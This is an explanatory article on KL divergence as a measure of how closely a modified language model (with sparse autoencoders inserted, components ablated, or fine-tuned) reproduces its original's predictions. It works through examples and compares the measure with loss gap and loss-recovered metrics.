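# KL Divergence as a Measure of a Modified Language Model's Faithfulness to Its Original

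## Why researchers study a changed copy of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training automatically sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, without anyone specifying the method the model will use. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method by looking inside the network. The network is often too tangled for this, so researchers change a copy of it. For example, they might retrain the copy into a simpler form, or switch off most of its parts to see whether the rest can still perform the task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far the copy's predictions have moved from the original's. A value of zero means that the predictions are identical. A small value is harder to interpret, and what it shows about the original model depends on what the copy is for.

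### From a context to a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a context (the tokens so far), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full list of probabilities is the model's next-token distribution.

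A language model passes the context through a stack of layers to produce logits. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each layer's work as two additions to the stream. An attention sublayer adds information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP) adds the result of processing each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher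 can replace one term and run the remaining layers on the result. Most of the changes described below rely on this.

The standard score for a language model's predictions is cross-entropy loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. On the texts used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), GPT-2 has a loss of 3.96 nats, which means its typical probability (a geometric mean) for the right token is about one in 52.

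### Four kinds of change

An unchanged network is hard to read neuron by neuron because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. So do single attention heads, the units that make up an attention sublayer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, concludes from this that the architecture's own parts are not the natural parts of the computation. Researchers therefore look for better parts, or for a changed version of the model whose parts are easier to tell apart.

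The most direct way to change a copy is to fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models until they could run without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes it hard to attribute an output to any one component.

**Inserting a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. Its encoder computes a strength for each of many features and sets nearly all the strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its strength and adds the results to approximately reconstruct the activation. One SAE that Chen, Engels and Tegmark trained for Google's Gemma-2-2B can have 64 of its 18,432 features active at a time (*Low-Rank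 Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, which a raw list of activations does not offer.

To insert the SAE, a researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, and lets the later layers continue. The model's weights stay the same, but its predictions change because the reconstruction leaves something out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that standard SAEs increased loss by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats across nine models. The increase for GPT-2 was 0.08, enough to lower the typical probability of the right token by about 8 per cent. The damage can look worse in larger models in terms of training compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, with an SAE of 16 million features inserted,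 did no better than a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Errors also accumulate when several SAEs are inserted at once. Chen and colleagues put five into Llama-3.1-8B and measured a loss of almost 10 nats, worse than that of a model that predicts from word frequency alone.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward sublayer's output from its input, so it can replace part of the model's computation, while an SAE only re-describes a state. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the feed-forward sublayers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can write to every later layer, and called the result a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, after they had excluded prompts that were easy for the original model.

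Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe ablation as running a model with a component disabled and measuring the effect on a task. The later layers still need an input from that component, so the researcher has to supply a replacement. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, distinguish three replacements: zeros, the component's average activation over a set of prompts, or its activation on another prompt (resampling). Each gives a different modified model, even when the same component is disabled.

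Ablation is also the usual test for a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads they believed were responsible. Geng and colleagues represent that circuit as 963 connections between components. When they kept only those connections and resampled everything else, the cut-down model gave the same answer as the full model on 99 per cent of the prompts set aside for testing.

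A researcher can also decompose a weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices and run the model with only some of them. A 768-by-768 matrix has almost 590,000 entries, but a matrix of that size formed by multiplying one column by one row can be specified with only 1,536 numbers. The full sum equals the original matrix, so the model's predictions change only when the researcher leaves out the parts that seem unnecessary for a given input.

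### Studying the copy for itself, or as a proxy

Baroni and colleagues say the altered models can be studied either as language models in their own right or as proxies for the original GPT-2 models. They advise caution with the second use because the internals are similar but not the same.

Whether a changed copy needs to be faithful to the original depends on what the conclusion is about. If the question is whether a language model can work at all without some component, a copy that works without it answers the question, however different its internals have become. Similarly, if a company plans to replace a model with a simplified version, an explanation needs to fit only the simplified version. Faithfulness to the original doesn't matter in either case, though the company will presumably want the new model to be about as good.

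Researchers also study a changed copy to learn how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that they study their replacement model as a proxy for the underlying model. The models they want to understand include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to the public. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical critique, compares this to the use of model organisms in biology, where a laboratory animal stands in for the species the biologist cares about. A result in mice is evidence about people only if there is some reason to think the two are alike in the relevant respect, and the same condition applies to a replacement model and its original.

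Unlike the biologist, interpretability researchers can run experiments on the original whenever they like. In an example from the critique, a replacement model indicated that a "Texas" feature becomes active on the way to the answer "Austin". Researchers then manipulated that feature in the original model, which answered "Sacramento". If the replacement model had misdescribed the original's computation, the predicted effect probably would not have appeared. Researchers can therefore use the copy to generate hypotheses and the original to test them.

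### Same outputs and same computation

A modified model can be faithful to the original in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives nearly the same outputs on stated inputs, and mechanistically faithful if it produces them by the same internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction, but they use the term "explanatory" faithfulness and apply it to explanations. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's over some distribution of inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms to show how behavioural faithfulness is possible without mechanistic faithfulness. Many different algorithms produce the same sorted list, so we can't tell from the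 list alone which one was used.

KL divergence is a behavioural measure. If p is the original model's next-token distribution and q the modified model's, KL(p||q) is the average of log p minus log q over tokens drawn from p. The formula uses only these output distributions, not activations or weights. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue formally that limiting the distance between overall outputs, whether by KL or some other measure, ensures only behavioural faithfulness. They propose a separate limit for every component, so that an explanation must be detailed enough to reproduce what each one does to within a chosen tolerance.

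KL divergence gives some evidence about mechanism. Two models that perform the same computation on the same input must produce the same output, so a large divergence proves that the computations differ somewhere. Matching outputs, however, do not prove that the computations are the same. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added correction terms to their replacement model so that its activations and logits matched the original's exactly. The divergence on that prompt is therefore zero, yet they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. To check, they made the same small disturbance in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

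A replacement model that matches the original's outputs is easily assumed to match its internal computation too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in language models of four sizes, using replacement models built from transcoders. To check these, it reports how often each replacement's top prediction agrees with the original's, and the KL divergence between the two. For the smallest model, the top predictions agreed 98.7 per cent of the time, and the paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't be the reason a certain type of circuit was not found at that size. That conclusion seems too strong. The high agreement makes it unlikely that the transcoders lost much that matters to the predictions, but they could have reached the same predictions through a shorter computation that bypasses the missing circuit.

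A copy has less room for such a shortcut when it must match the original more closely. Olah observes that if two sorting programs had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, not just on the final list, they would probably have to be the same program. A transcoder that must reproduce each layer's output is similarly constrained. A copy that has to match only the final distribution is much freer, although Olah also constructs a small example in which even a one-step substitute learns the wrong mechanism.

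### Why not compare the weights?

A model's weights determine everything it does, but the distance they have moved is not a reliable measure of how much its behavior has changed. Two networks can have weights that are far apart and still make identical predictions, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Olah gives two ways to get from one such setting to another. The first is to reorder the neurons in a layer, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. A feed-forward sublayer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, which can be put in any order. The second is to rescale a neuron's weights. If a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 have the same effect as 4 and 1.5, because the product is 6 in both cases.

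A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so a wholesale reordering is unlikely in practice. Even so, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, because a large change to some weights can barely affect the output, while a slight change to others alters it noticeably. Comparing weights also cannot detect two of the four kinds of change, inserting an SAE and ablating an attention head, because both leave every original weight as it was, however far the predictions move.

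## How the KL divergence between two language models is computed

Comparing the models' outputs instead of their weights avoids these difficulties. KL divergence is simple to calculate, but the result depends a good deal on which contexts a researcher averages over and which model's probabilities weight the log-probability differences.

### One context

Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, writes the divergence for one context as a sum over the vocabulary:

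KL(p||q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

As before, p belongs to the original model and q to the modified one. The difference in brackets is the log-ratio of token i. In the three-token example used earlier to illustrate the softmax, the original logits are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a modification lowers the first logit by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2.

| Token | Original logit | Modified logit | p | q | log p − log q | Contribution |
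|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.665 | 0.583 | 0.131 | 0.087 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.245 | 0.320 | −0.269 | −0.066 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.096 | −0.069 | −0.006 |

The contributions add up to about 0.015 nats (0.0154 before rounding). Two of them are negative because the modified model gives those tokens more probability than the original does, but the total is never negative for any two distributions. The total has no upper limit, because a token's log-ratio can be arbitrarily large when the original gives the token a reasonable probability and the modified model gives it almost none. The total is still always finite, because a softmax over finite logits never outputs exactly zero.

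With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is measured in bits, as in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One nat is about 1.44 bits. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses coding theory to explain the divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from one model with a code designed for the other. In the example, this is 0.022 extra bits per token.

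When the two models are almost identical, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and rounding errors can be larger than the total. In the table, the contributions of A and B are each more than four times the total. Amos shows that this gets worse as the distributions approach each other, since each contribution shrinks in proportion to the change while the total shrinks with its square. Amos avoids the problem by adding qᵢ − pᵢ to each term. These additions sum to zero, so the total stays the same, but every term is now non-negative and nothing cancels. For divergences around 0.01 nats, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic should be precise enough without this correction. The 16-bit formats that many language models run in are riskier. For example, bfloat16 stores numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 1/16, which is coarse compared with a logit change of 0.2.

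### An evaluation text

A single context shows little of a model's behaviour, so researchers average the KL divergence over an evaluation text. They run both models on the same tokens, so both have the same context at every position. At each position they compute the sum above from the two full distributions, then take the mean over all positions. Unlike cross-entropy loss, the sum at a given position does not depend on which token actually comes next in the text. That token affects only the later positions, where it is part of the context.

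The full distributions take up a lot of memory. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that a Gemma model produces about 262 million probabilities for a text of 1,024 tokens, nearly a tenth of the number of weights in the smaller Gemma. A one-off measurement is manageable because a program can process a few positions at a time and keep only a running total.

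Some papers report a sum over positions instead of a mean, and a sum grows with the length of the text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* recommends dividing by the number of tokens if the models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and by the number of bytes if they don't. A modified copy normally keeps the original's tokenizer, so nats per token is the natural unit. A mean over all positions also gives long texts more weight than short ones. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines a divergence for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so each prompt counts once, though a prompt with a longer answer may have a larger divergence.

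### Direction, and measures without one

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(p||q) weights the log-ratios by the original model's probabilities, while KL(q||p) reverses the ratio and weights it by the modified model's. Suppose the original model gives two tokens 49.5 per cent each and a third 1 per cent, and the modified model gives the first token 98 per cent and the other two 1 per cent each. KL(p||q) is then 1.59 nats and KL(q||p) is 0.63. If the models trade places, so that the original is nearly certain of one token and the modified model splits its probability between two, the two values swap as well. KL(p||q) is therefore large mainly when the modified model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the original, and KL(q||p) is large mainly when it gives much more probability to tokens that were unlikely.

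Amos calls these the forward and reverse directions. When a model is too simple to match its target exactly, training on forward KL typically spreads its probability over everything the target covers, while training on reverse KL often concentrates it on one of the target's peaks. Covering everything is not always sensible, because a single-peaked approximation to a two-peaked distribution can be centred on implausible values, according to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh.

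For testing faithfulness, KL(p||q), where p is the original model, seems the better default because the test is whether the modified model reproduces what the original does. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, uses this direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model towards answers that people rate highly, usually adds a penalty in the opposite direction, KL(modified||original), but Yin and colleagues describe a related method that uses KL(original||modified). Papers also differ in which model they call p. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses p for the fine-tuned model and q for the model it started from.

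Symmetric measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoid the choice of direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of two KL divergences, each comparing one of the distributions with the average of both. It can't exceed about 0.69 nats. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL divergence (0.0039 nats in the three-token example), so mistaking one measure for the other makes the change look about four times smaller or larger than it is.

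Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. In the example it is 0.08, because token A loses 8 percentage points. Total variation is the easiest of the measures to explain, but a rise from 0 to 1 per cent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 51 per cent.

### Reading the number

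A KL divergence such as 0.01 nats is hard to interpret on its own, but three mathematical results relate it to changes in logits, probabilities and whole texts.

For small changes, KL(p||q) is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under p. In the example, the logits changed by −0.2, 0.2 and 0. Half the variance of these changes is 0.0147, and the exact divergence is 0.0154. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why the approximation is quadratic. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and the first nonzero term of its Taylor expansion is quadratic. For a softmax, that term contains the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) shows that this matrix amounts to a variance under the model's probabilities.

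By this rule, a divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14 in the logit changes, so a typical token's probability rises or falls by a factor of about 1.15. Doubling every logit change quadruples the divergence. Adding the same constant to all the logits adds nothing to the divergence, and changes to tokens with negligible probability add almost nothing. The rule gives the same value for KL(p||q) and KL(q||p), so the choice between them matters little for small, evenly distributed changes. In the example, the reverse divergence is 0.0161.

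The federated learning paper also proves that, for logit changes of any size, the divergence is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared changes. This bound is often useless with a real vocabulary. If each of GPT-2's 50,257 logits changed by 0.1, the bound would be 126 nats, while the variance argument shows that the divergence could not exceed 0.005 nats.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested a version of the rule on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They added vectors to an intermediate activation in 64 random directions and at 14 strengths. The divergence predicted by the quadratic formula closely matched the measured value. This test was harder than the one in the table because the prediction also had to approximate how the later layers would pass on the change. The output was sensitive to only a few dozen of several thousand directions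 at a time (medians of 23 to 47 in the four models). A large change inside a model can therefore produce a small divergence if it lies mostly in the other directions.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. If the divergence at one context is 0.01, total variation is at most 0.071, so no token or set of tokens can have gained or lost more than about 7 percentage points of probability. In the three-token example, the bound is 0.088 and the actual total variation is 0.082, so the bound can be fairly tight. When the divergence is averaged over positions, the inequality limits only the average total variation, and single positions may far exceed that limit.

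Pinsker's inequality does not limit probability ratios, and Amos notes that a small divergence doesn't bound all of them. Suppose a rare token has a probability of 0.01 per cent under the original model p and 1 per cent under the modified model q, with the other tokens scaled down to make room. The token's probability has risen a hundredfold, yet KL(p||q) is only 0.0095 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), is 0.036 nats, nearly four times as large. A researcher who worries that a change has made some rare output more common should compute the reverse divergence too, or check the token's probability directly.

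**Whole texts.** The divergence between two models' distributions over complete texts equals the sum of the expected next-token divergences at each position. This is the chain rule, which Amini and colleagues restate from earlier work. If each token contributes 0.01 nats, the divergence over 500-token texts is 5 nats, and a text written by the original model is typically about 150 times less probable under the modified model (e⁵ ≈ 148). Pinsker's inequality is uninformative at 5 nats because its upper limit on the total variation distance is above 1, and that distance can never exceed 1.

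Differences that are hard to detect in one prediction can thus become easy to detect over a page, just as a coin's slight bias does over many tosses. If the 5 nats build up evenly over a 500-token text, someone who could compute both models' probabilities for the text would correctly guess which model wrote it about 94 per cent of the time. An ordinary reader might not notice any difference.

### Fixed text and the model's own samples

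The chain rule for KL(p||q) requires contexts generated by the original model. A fixed evaluation text comes from another source, usually people, so multiplying its average divergence per token by 500 gives only a rough estimate of the divergence over 500 generated tokens.

Using fixed text gives every modified model the same contexts, which makes comparisons between them repeatable. It also requires no text generation and lets researchers choose the subject matter. But it doesn't show how the modified model drifts when it writes its own text. An early deviation becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and may lead to contexts the original model would rarely have produced. To measure divergence in those contexts, researchers need samples from the modified model, which naturally provide an estimate of KL(q||p) over whole texts.

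### Estimating the divergence over whole texts

Researchers cannot compute the KL divergence over whole texts exactly, because it is a sum over infinitely many possible texts, so they usually use a Monte Carlo estimate. To estimate KL(p||q), where p is the original model and q is the modified one, they generate texts with p, compute log p − log q for each complete text, and average the results. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this method needs only each generated token's log-probability under both models, not the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

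The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. It can even be negative, although the true divergence is never negative. In the three-token example, a single sample from p is token B or C about a third of the time, and both have negative log-ratios. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 0.17, eleven times the divergence, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the divergence would take about 12,000 samples. The relative error is larger for closer models because, by the quadratic rule, the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. A copy with a hundredth of the divergence needs a hundred times as many samples for the same relative accuracy.

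Researchers have tried other formulas on the same samples. One is half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that this estimate has a smaller error than the plain one when there are few samples, but loses its advantage when there are many because it is biased. Another formula, which John Schulman popularised, adds q/p − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero, so the estimate remains unbiased, and it is also never negative. In the three-token example, this formula gives single-sample estimates between 0.002 and 0.040, while the plain log-ratio gives estimates between −0.27 and 0.13.

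Schulman's formula can fail badly on whole texts. Amini and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and fine-tuned it to write positive ones. They generated 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts and estimated the divergence from the fine-tuned model to its starting point in several ways. The plain estimate was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one text per prompt. Schulman's formula gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review, which was far more probable under the starting model, so the ratio q/p in the formula became very large.

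In their own method, Amini and colleagues apply a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. They use the sampled texts only as contexts. At each position they replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence over the full vocabulary, then add up the positions. In effect, this is the procedure for a fixed evaluation text, applied to text that a model has generated. It removes the random variation from which token came next, but not from which contexts the sampled text passed through. Every term is an exact KL divergence, so the total can't be negative, and they prove that the variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. In their experiment the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so about half as many samples would give the same precision. The extra work is small because both models have to compute scores for the whole vocabulary anyway.

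The sampling formulas do not work the same way on fixed text. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, Schulman's estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the model the formula requires. On tokens from any other source, its average is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. The exact sum over the vocabulary avoids this problem because it does not use a sampled next token.

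*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* estimates whole-text divergences from a fixed set of 10,000 short texts. It computes each model's log-probability for every text, then takes half the variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities. This applies the quadratic rule to whole texts instead of tokens. The method takes little enough computation to compare a thousand models, but it assumes that both models approximate the distribution the texts came from. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the same approximation and reports bits per byte. These figures are not directly comparable with a mean over positions in nats per token, even after converting the units.

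### Compared with counting matching answers

A simpler test is to count how often the two models have the same most likely token. The resulting percentage is easy to understand, but it ignores most of each distribution. In the three-token example, the models agree perfectly by this measure, even though token A's probability has fallen by 8 percentage points. The test can also exaggerate small differences. If the original model gives two tokens 50 and 49 per cent and the modified model gives them 49 and 50, the most likely tokens no longer match, but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats.

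KL divergence uses every probability the two models assign, and it can be computed on any text without labels because the modified model is compared with the original. Many circuit studies instead use a score for a particular task, such as how far the logit of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a search for a high score can select a circuit that does the task more strongly than the full model. Such a circuit represents the original poorly despite its excellent score. KL divergence penalises a circuit for exceeding the original model's performance as well as for falling short of it.

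The KL divergence is also differentiable, while a count of matches jumps whenever two tokens swap ranks. Amos shows that the gradient of KL(p||q) with respect to the modified model's logits is q − p. Training therefore raises the logits of tokens whose probability is too low and lowers those of tokens whose probability is too high, so the divergence can be used as a training target as well as a test.

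The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the unmodified model, because p and q are equal there. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses a fast method that estimates each connection's importance from the gradient of a chosen metric. With KL divergence as the metric, every connection would appear to have no importance, so the paper uses task scores instead. *Beyond Patching* describes a later version that works with KL divergence because it takes gradients at several points between the normal run and the altered one.

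## How KL divergence differs from a change in loss

Researchers who modify a model often report how much its cross-entropy loss rises, either alongside the KL divergence or instead of it. Both numbers are in nats per token, and they are similar for many kinds of damage. But the change in loss compares how well the original and modified models predict a text, while the KL divergence compares their predictions with each other.

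### The loss gap as a difference between two divergences

Let d be the true distribution of the next token in some context, meaning how often each token would follow that context in the kind of text the researcher has chosen. A model's expected loss in that context is its negative log-probability averaged over tokens drawn from d. For the original model this equals the entropy of d, which no model can avoid, plus KL(d||p). For the modified model it equals the same entropy plus KL(d||q). Subtracting one from the other cancels the entropy and leaves the loss gap:

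loss gap = KL(d||q) − KL(d||p) = Σᵢ dᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

KL(p||q) averages the same log-ratios as the change in loss, but over tokens drawn from the original model's distribution p instead of the text's distribution d. The two are therefore guaranteed to be equal only when p matches d. We can't observe d directly because a text shows only one continuation per context, but we can estimate the change in loss by averaging log p − log q over the tokens that occur in the text.

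Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with d = (0.7, 0.3) and p = (0.6, 0.4). The table gives both measures for four modified models.

| Modified model q | Loss gap (nats) | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| (0.789, 0.211) | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | −0.022 | 0.023 |
| (0.61, 0.39) | −0.004 | 0.0002 |

In the first row, the modification moves 20 percentage points of probability from one token to the other, but the loss hardly changes. The original gave the first token 10 points too little and the copy gives it 10 points too much, and these errors raise the loss by almost the same amount. In the second row, the losses are the same to three decimal places. In the third, the copy matches the text perfectly, so its loss is as low as possible, and the divergence of 0.023 nats comes entirely from this improvement. A copy can therefore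 match or beat the original's loss and still behave differently. The change in loss can also be larger than the KL divergence. In the last row, a tiny step in the right direction lowers the loss by 19 times the KL divergence.

A short calculation with the softmax gives the exact difference. If Δzᵢ is the change in token i's logit, then

loss gap = KL(p||q) + Σᵢ (pᵢ − dᵢ) Δzᵢ

The extra term is negative when the modification raises the logits of tokens that the original underestimated, and positive when it raises those of tokens that the original overestimated. If the changes are unrelated to the original's errors, the term averages roughly zero over a long text, and the loss gap and the KL divergence are about equal. This is probably why rounding errors and imperfect SAE reconstructions often give similar values on both. Fine-tuning, however, changes the logits in order to correct the original's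 errors. Baroni and colleagues' control copy of GPT-2, which they fine-tuned without removing anything, had a lower loss than the original, so a researcher who looked only at the loss gap would see only an improvement.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a model can change a lot without its loss changing. They studied quantised models, whose weights take up fewer bits than the original's, and plotted the change in each token's log-probability across a text. The changes looked like symmetric noise, which cancels in an average. This argument doesn't quite work if the noise is in the logits. The softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so noise unrelated to the model's errors raises the loss by about as much as the KL divergence. But this rise is easy to miss in a plot of individual tokens. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, a token's log-probability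 typically changes by about 0.14, so the plot would look symmetric even though the average had shifted by 0.01.

By the same figures, the loss gap takes more text to estimate than the KL divergence does. With a spread of 0.14 per token, estimating the loss gap with a standard error of 0.001 nats takes about 20,000 tokens. The KL divergence avoids this error because it does not depend on which token came next.

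### Loss recovered

A loss gap of 0.1 nats is hard to judge by itself, so papers on SAEs often rescale it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the loss recovered as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss under zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

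Zero ablation is too low a bar, because zeroing the residual stream at some layer deletes everything the model has computed about the text up to that point. Suppose this left GPT-2 assigning equal probability to each of its 50,257 tokens. Its loss would rise from 3.96 to 10.8 nats, so the denominator would be about 6.9. An SAE that adds 0.08 nats would then score 98.8 per cent. One that adds 0.5 nats would still score 93 per cent, even though it cuts the typical probability of the right token by 39 per cent.

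The denominator also depends on where the SAE is placed. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that a single attention or feed-forward sublayer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so ablating one sublayer does far less harm than ablating the stream. If zeroing a sublayer's output raises the loss by only 0.4 nats, an SAE there that raises it by 0.08 nats scores 80 per cent. Percentages from different places in a model are therefore not comparable, even when the SAEs raise the loss by the same amount.

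*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) criticised the measure for this reason. The paper's SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, mentioned earlier, recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. The paper gave that figure in a footnote and proposed a different scale.

### Pretraining compute recovered

Their alternative expresses the modified model's loss as an amount of training. Larger training runs give lower losses, and a developer that has trained a series of similar models knows roughly what loss a given amount of compute produces. Researchers insert the SAE, measure the loss, and work out how much compute a model of the same family would need to reach that loss. The earlier figure of a tenth of GPT-4's compute comes from this method and refers to pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

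Recovering 98.2 per cent of the loss and recovering 10 per cent of the compute describe the same loss. The percentages differ so much because the last small improvements in loss take most of the compute. Suppose that, for some family of models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. A modified model with a loss gap of 0.2 nats then matches a model trained with 10 per cent of the original's compute. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 32 per cent, and a gap of 0.02 to 79 per cent. Compute recovered seems the better scale for explaining what a large model can do that a smaller one can't, since those abilities all lie within the last few per cent of the loss recovered.

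However, outsiders can rarely use it because it requires losses from a series of models trained in the same way. It also still measures how well the modified model predicts text. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have the same average loss as a much smaller model while making quite different predictions from both that model and the original GPT-4.

### What papers on sparse autoencoders report

Gao and colleagues reported both the loss gap and the KL divergence. As they made their SAEs larger while keeping the number of active features fixed, both measures fell in a regular way as the squared reconstruction error fell. Lieberum and colleagues, who released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, mainly used the raw loss gap averaged over about two million tokens. Their second measure was the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction's squared error divided by the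 squared error from always predicting the average activation. They noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

The two measures gave different results in one of their experiments. They took SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and inserted them into the version Google fine-tuned to follow instructions. The loss rose only slightly more than it did with SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model, but the transfer looked less successful when measured by unexplained variance. They speculate that fine-tuning added some chat-specific features, which the base model's SAEs missed and which matter little for predicting the next token. If so, an SAE can miss the features a researcher is looking for while barely raising the loss.

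*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, using loss recovered to measure reconstruction. SAE papers usually compare designs by how much fidelity they achieve with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues call this trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE. For example, an SAE with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature, without showing how the model organises information. Neither loss recovered nor KL divergence would detect this problem, because the reconstructions leave the model's predictions unchanged.

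Their results show the same problem in ordinary SAEs. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested subsets of features so that the smaller subsets also have to reconstruct the activation, did worse than some rivals on sparsity and fidelity but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features. These were mainly the measures that test whether a feature matches one concept and whether different concepts have separate features. Larger SAEs generally recovered more of the loss, but in every design except Matryoshka they also had clearly more absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

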